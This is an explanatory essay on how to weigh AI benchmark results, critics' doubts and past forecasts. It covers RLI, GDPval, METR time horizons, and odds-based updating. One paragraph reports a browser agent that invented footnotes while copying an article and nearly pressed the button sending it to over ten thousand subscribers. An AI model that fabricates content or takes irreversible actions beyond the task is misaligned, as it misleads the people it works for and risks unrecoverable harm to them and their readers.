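The tests may also overstate what AI can do, because someone has done part of the job before the model starts. For each RLI project, the freelancer who had completed the work supplied the brief and files, and the testers made sure these contained enough information. They also excluded projects that required contact with the client. In ordinary freelance work, finding out what the client wants can be the hardest part. Medical chatbots did much worse when members of the public had to supply the facts, and a vague email from an office worker could cause similar problems.

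Office workers also have to find the right information among many irrelevant files. APEX-Agents imitates this by adding duplicate files and documents from other projects. The best model scored 30% on APEX-Agents in February 2026, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents tasks take experts about two hours and GDPval tasks take seven. The extra files may explain part of the difference, but APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, so the comparison can't show how much the files matter.

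Graders also don't face the consequences of accepting bad work. An error in a price quotation, for example, costs nothing until a customer accepts the quotation. RLI's evaluators have a fixed time for each project, and Brand and Burnham could not tell what GDPval or RLI did to make judges assess work as paying customers would instead of reacting to its appearance. A win rate also treats all losses alike. If a model loses 26 comparisons in 100, some of its losing reports may be slightly less clear than a professional's, while others may contain a mistake that would lose the client.

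Ho came close to a mistake of the second kind. For his third task, he had ChatGPT's browser agent copy an article from Google Docs to Substack, which hosts Epoch AI's newsletter. The agent transferred the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent did not press it, and Ho stepped in. A grader who saw only the finished page would have marked down the footnotes without knowing that the article might have been sent.

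The choice of projects also affects RLI's results in the opposite direction. RLI excludes work that evaluators could not easily view in a web browser, including back-end programming, and contains a large share of visual work. Models are generally better at code and text than at images and video, so an index with more ordinary programming would probably have shown higher automation rates.

Even a perfect score on any of these tests would not mean that a model could take over somebody's job. Brand and Burnham expect a model with such a score to change office work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Ho gives an example from Epoch AI's podcast. If a model became better than the staff at preparing questions for a guest, the staff would still need to understand the answers during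 the recording and think of good follow-up questions.

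## How to tell fair doubt from refusal to accept a result

Someone who calls a model's score inflated may be right, as Martínez was about GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, or may say so about every result, whatever the evidence. The questions in the table help readers tell the two apart, and readers can put matching questions to a developer who announces a result.

| | A doubt | A developer's claim |
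|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Does it name a way the result could be wrong? | Does it name the task, the harness and the number of attempts? |
| Could evidence overturn it? | Does the doubter say what would remove the doubt? | Has the developer published enough for others to find a mistake? |
| Is it fair to people and models alike? | Would it also disqualify competent people? | Does it compare the model with a suitable group of people? |
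| Does it change after a check? | Does the doubter drop it if the result holds? | Does the developer correct it if the result fails? |

A fair doubt identifies a specific fault that others can check. Lawsen's objection to Apple's river-crossing puzzles does this, because anyone can work out whether six pairs can cross in a three-person boat. "It's all hype" gives readers nothing to check. A doubter should also be able to say what evidence would settle the matter. For suspected contamination, that might be a high score on unpublished questions.

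One rejected piece of work does not prove that a model lacks an ability. By that standard, nearly every person would lack it too, since software maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes in METR's review. But it can be reasonable to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person with the same exam result, because the person's education and past work provide further evidence.

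Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, dropped a doubt when the evidence changed. In 2025 he wrote that even the strongest language models were no match for top human forecasters on questions about politics or society. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that they were close. AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on one forecasting benchmark and held five of the top ten places in a public tournament. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the new view, but anyone can look up the tournament rankings. He still thinks his earlier statement was probably true when he made it.

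Developers' claims, like doubts, vary in how easily they can be refuted. OpenAI's phrase "Professional outputs that match industry standards" is so vague that hardly any result could refute it. Its announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems was specific enough for Bloom to refute, and Kevin Weil deleted it. Readers can also take a result to mean more than the researchers intended. Discussing METR's time horizons in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) writes that a measure loses precision when it becomes a meme.

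A claim can fail these tests and still be true. For example, GPT-4 did pass the bar exam, although OpenAI gave no source for its percentile. The tests only help readers judge whether someone is arguing in a way that evidence could correct.

### Weighing evidence with odds

Suppose someone puts the odds that a new model can solve a certain kind of accounting problem at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The developer then reports a high score on a public set of such problems. To take this into account, the person multiplies the odds by:

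chance of this result if the model has the ability ÷ chance of this result if it lacks the ability

A model with the ability might get such a score 90% of the time, while one without it might do so 45% of the time, because it had seen the answers in training or the developer reported only its best test. The multiplier is then 2. Suppose an outside group then runs the model on unseen problems, and it scores well again. If that would happen 80% of the time with the ability and 8% without it, the multiplier is 10.

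| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Developer's score on public questions | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Independent run on unseen questions | 10 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

Both multipliers are judgements, because calculating them would require a long record of announcements and knowing in each case whether the model really had the ability. Epoch AI's runs provide some relevant evidence. They broadly matched eight scores that developers had published, which is a reason to trust developers' arithmetic. But Epoch AI used the same public questions, so its check could not have detected contamination.

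The first multiplier shrinks towards 1 if the answers have been online for years or if the developer chose the test from many. The second shrinks if the unseen questions closely resemble ones the developer trained on, if there are few of them, or if the tester depends on the developer for money. With a second multiplier of 3 instead of 10, the final odds would be only 3 to 2, or 60%.

As with repeated failures on a puzzle, multiplying in this way assumes that the results do not share a flaw. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, describes asking two or three other models to look for errors in a promising argument. He does not treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent, and he reads the argument critically himself. If one model's approval multiplied the odds that the argument is correct by 4, three independent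 approvals would multiply them by 64. If the three models always made the same mistakes, their combined approval would multiply the odds by only 4.

A bad result has to count too. On the same assumptions, the model would do badly on the unseen problems 20% of the time if it had the ability and 92% if it did not, so a bad result would cut the odds that it has the ability from 1:2 to about 1:9. An enthusiast who would have explained away that failure is not entitled to multiply the odds by 10 after a success. A sceptic who refuses to accept any result is in effect multiplying the odds by 1 every time.

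Still, two people can reasonably disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 100 would have reached only 1 to 5 after both good results and could fairly ask for another test.

### "It only matches patterns"

Language models learn from patterns in text, so this argument has to claim more than that. Its strongest version predicts that a model will fail when a question looks familiar but has a different answer, or when a problem is unlike anything in its training data. A model that is right for the wrong reasons is risky to rely on, because its user can't tell when those reasons will stop working. As evidence for this concern, some models answered 40% to 50% of medical questions correctly after researchers hid the question text and left only the four options. The subheading of Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the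 science as "far from settled".

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has studied AI and human thought for four decades. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do, and how researchers could better measure machine cognition. This matters because a model that works differently from people doesn't necessarily lack ability. As Millière and Rathkopf argue, a model with a strange but general method can still be competent.

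The best way to answer the pattern-matching argument is to test models on problems with no stored answer to match. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and other models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Most human proofs recombine known techniques, so it is a weak objection that the models' proofs do too. If "matching patterns" includes proving an open conjecture, we can no longer use the phrase to predict what a model will fail at.

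A critic's argument is sound when the critic names a change to the task that a competent person would handle and shows that the model does not. De Neufville suspected that language models could not produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but gave up that view when they began to solve important open problems.

### "It still fails at easy things"

People who have one skill tend to have related ones. If an accountant can merge the accounts of 20 companies, an employer doesn't check whether she can copy a figure correctly. The employer should check this with a model, because a model's success at the harder task is much weaker evidence that it can do the easier one.

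Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, bases his case mainly on reliability. In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and some people reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this figure required only 50% success and covered only software tasks. He also thought the result did not show that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

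The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the horizon at 80% success was indeed much shorter, at 3 hours 6 minutes. But the longest 80% horizon on 20 April had been an hour and a half, so the stricter measure had doubled in under three weeks. Marcus also suspected that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters instead of larger models. That matters for predicting future progress, but users of the model get the tools too.

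In November 2026 Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", or almost AGI, because it still does much worse than people at parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. From a single request, Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing so.

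Mollick then asked the model to recreate, in an engaging way, a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem in minutes but had not noticed any of them on its own. Mollick wasn't always sure whether to blame the model or his own instructions. His tests are demonstrations by one enthusiastic user, but he reports the failures in enough detail for others to look for the same ones.

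The main weakness of this argument is that "easy" means easy for people. Few mathematicians can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, though a pocket calculator does it instantly, and nobody concludes that those who can't are unable to do mathematics. Examples of easy failures also go out of date. Critics used to mock models for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but de Neufville notes that models now count them correctly.

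A model's failure at an easy task counts against a claim about its abilities when the claimed work requires that task. A model that invents court cases is not fit to practise law unsupervised, but inventing cases has no bearing on whether its proof of a theorem is valid.

### "Critics always move the goalposts"

Enthusiasts complain that sceptics name a barrier, watch a model cross it and then name another without becoming any less confident. The blogger theahura (2026) builds on this complaint in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that "AI cannot do X" was once a reasonable starting assumption but that the burden of proof should now have shifted. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and then train a model on the recordings, so, in theahura's view, anyone who thinks a task will stay out of reach should explain why.

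This is a good argument against confident predictions that AI will never do something. But a general expectation of progress doesn't show that a particular model can do a particular job today. For example, none of the models in Epoch AI's November tests met its standard for an employee.

People can also have good reasons to change a test. OpenAI, which is not sceptical about AI, abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and leaked answers. ARC Prize said when it released its games that a top score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's success. Mitchell and Riley now have mixed feelings about a test they both used to like, Riley (2026) writes in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. Such a change of mind is fair if the fault they see in the test would also have bothered them while models were failing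 it.

It is fair to accuse a critic of moving the goalposts if they said in advance that a certain result would show an ability, then denied the ability after the result came in without finding a flaw in the result. The accusation is unfair to critics as a group, because different critics set different standards.

Marcus publishes forecasts, which makes this easier to judge. In May he expected Mythos to complete under 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. The best agent in July, Claude Fable 5, completed 16.1%. That was a different model, so its score doesn't strictly settle the forecast, but 20% was a good guide to what the best agents could do. He did worse on mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with foreseeing AI's success at open problems in July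 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

By November, Marcus was writing mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI companies have never been reliably profitable and that their models still lack reliability and follow instructions poorly. He admits he was wrong to expect high company valuations to end much sooner than they did. He may be right about the valuations, but falling share prices are poor evidence about what a model can do, since a company can lose money on a product that works. He also writes that nobody will be surprised if AI-written code turns out to have caused a large Microsoft outage, but this is only a suspicion until someone finds the cause.

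### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened in AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

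| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse, but they count for less than four independent mistakes, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. The forecasters overestimated another technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters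 did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

A later survey went better. The website AI Digest asked 421 people how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
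| Cybench, a test of computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. Their main overestimate of a test score, on SWE-bench Verified, may be partly due to errors in the test. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems, but OpenAI's later audit found more. Many FrontierMath problems also turned out to contain errors, so the accurate forecast for that test doesn't mean that people had correctly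 judged the models' mathematical ability.

Forecasts made since then have mostly been too low. In spring 2026, another panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR published its figure for Mythos, 3 hours 6 minutes, before the survey closed.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 28 years early, though formal validation could take several years. In November Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027,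 although he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He has an interest in showing that people underestimated AI, but he also reports that his own 2026 revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts predicted even these gains too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and developing into superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. By October 2026, according to Todd, overall progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

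Company leaders have made bolder predictions. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026) lists as a miss Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September came true, but the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so this is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

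The most famous overestimate came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10%. They are in short supply, and their average salary rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025.

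Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists from his advice. The figures on jobs and pay show that the advice was bad, since following it would have made the shortage worse. But they don't test the prediction, which would require comparing AI and radiologists on the same scans.

Besides reading scans, radiologists consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed doctor makes the final interpretation. AI tools have helped make scans cheaper and quicker, which increases demand for scans, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Radiologists might therefore have kept their jobs even if a model had read every scan perfectly.

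In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and, according to The Decoder, thinks the general direction of his forecast was right. This position is more reasonable, but narrower than telling people to stop training for the profession. People who make strong claims for AI, like its critics, sometimes change what they are claiming after the results come in.

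### Capability and its effects

Forecasters who underestimated test scores were often right that daily life would change slowly. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and argue that people and organisations will limit the speed of change more than the technology will.

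In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable, because many readers had taken it to mean unimpressive. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers in July that "We're not AI skeptics". He also said that a sudden break with past trends could make the framework fail, for example if AI began to improve itself by automating AI research.

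Their main thesis has not changed, but the focus of their work has. Their newsletter, then called *AI Snake Oil*, used to deal with the present effects of AI. In November 2026 they announced a research organisation, founded with Rishi Bommasani, that will measure, among other things, progress towards self-improving AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

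According to theahura, the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. If it does, slow-moving organisations might delay job losses without preventing them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment regularly with newer models, so new results could remove their doubt about open-ended research. If reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, the gap will have narrowed on a test that Kapoor and colleagues chose.
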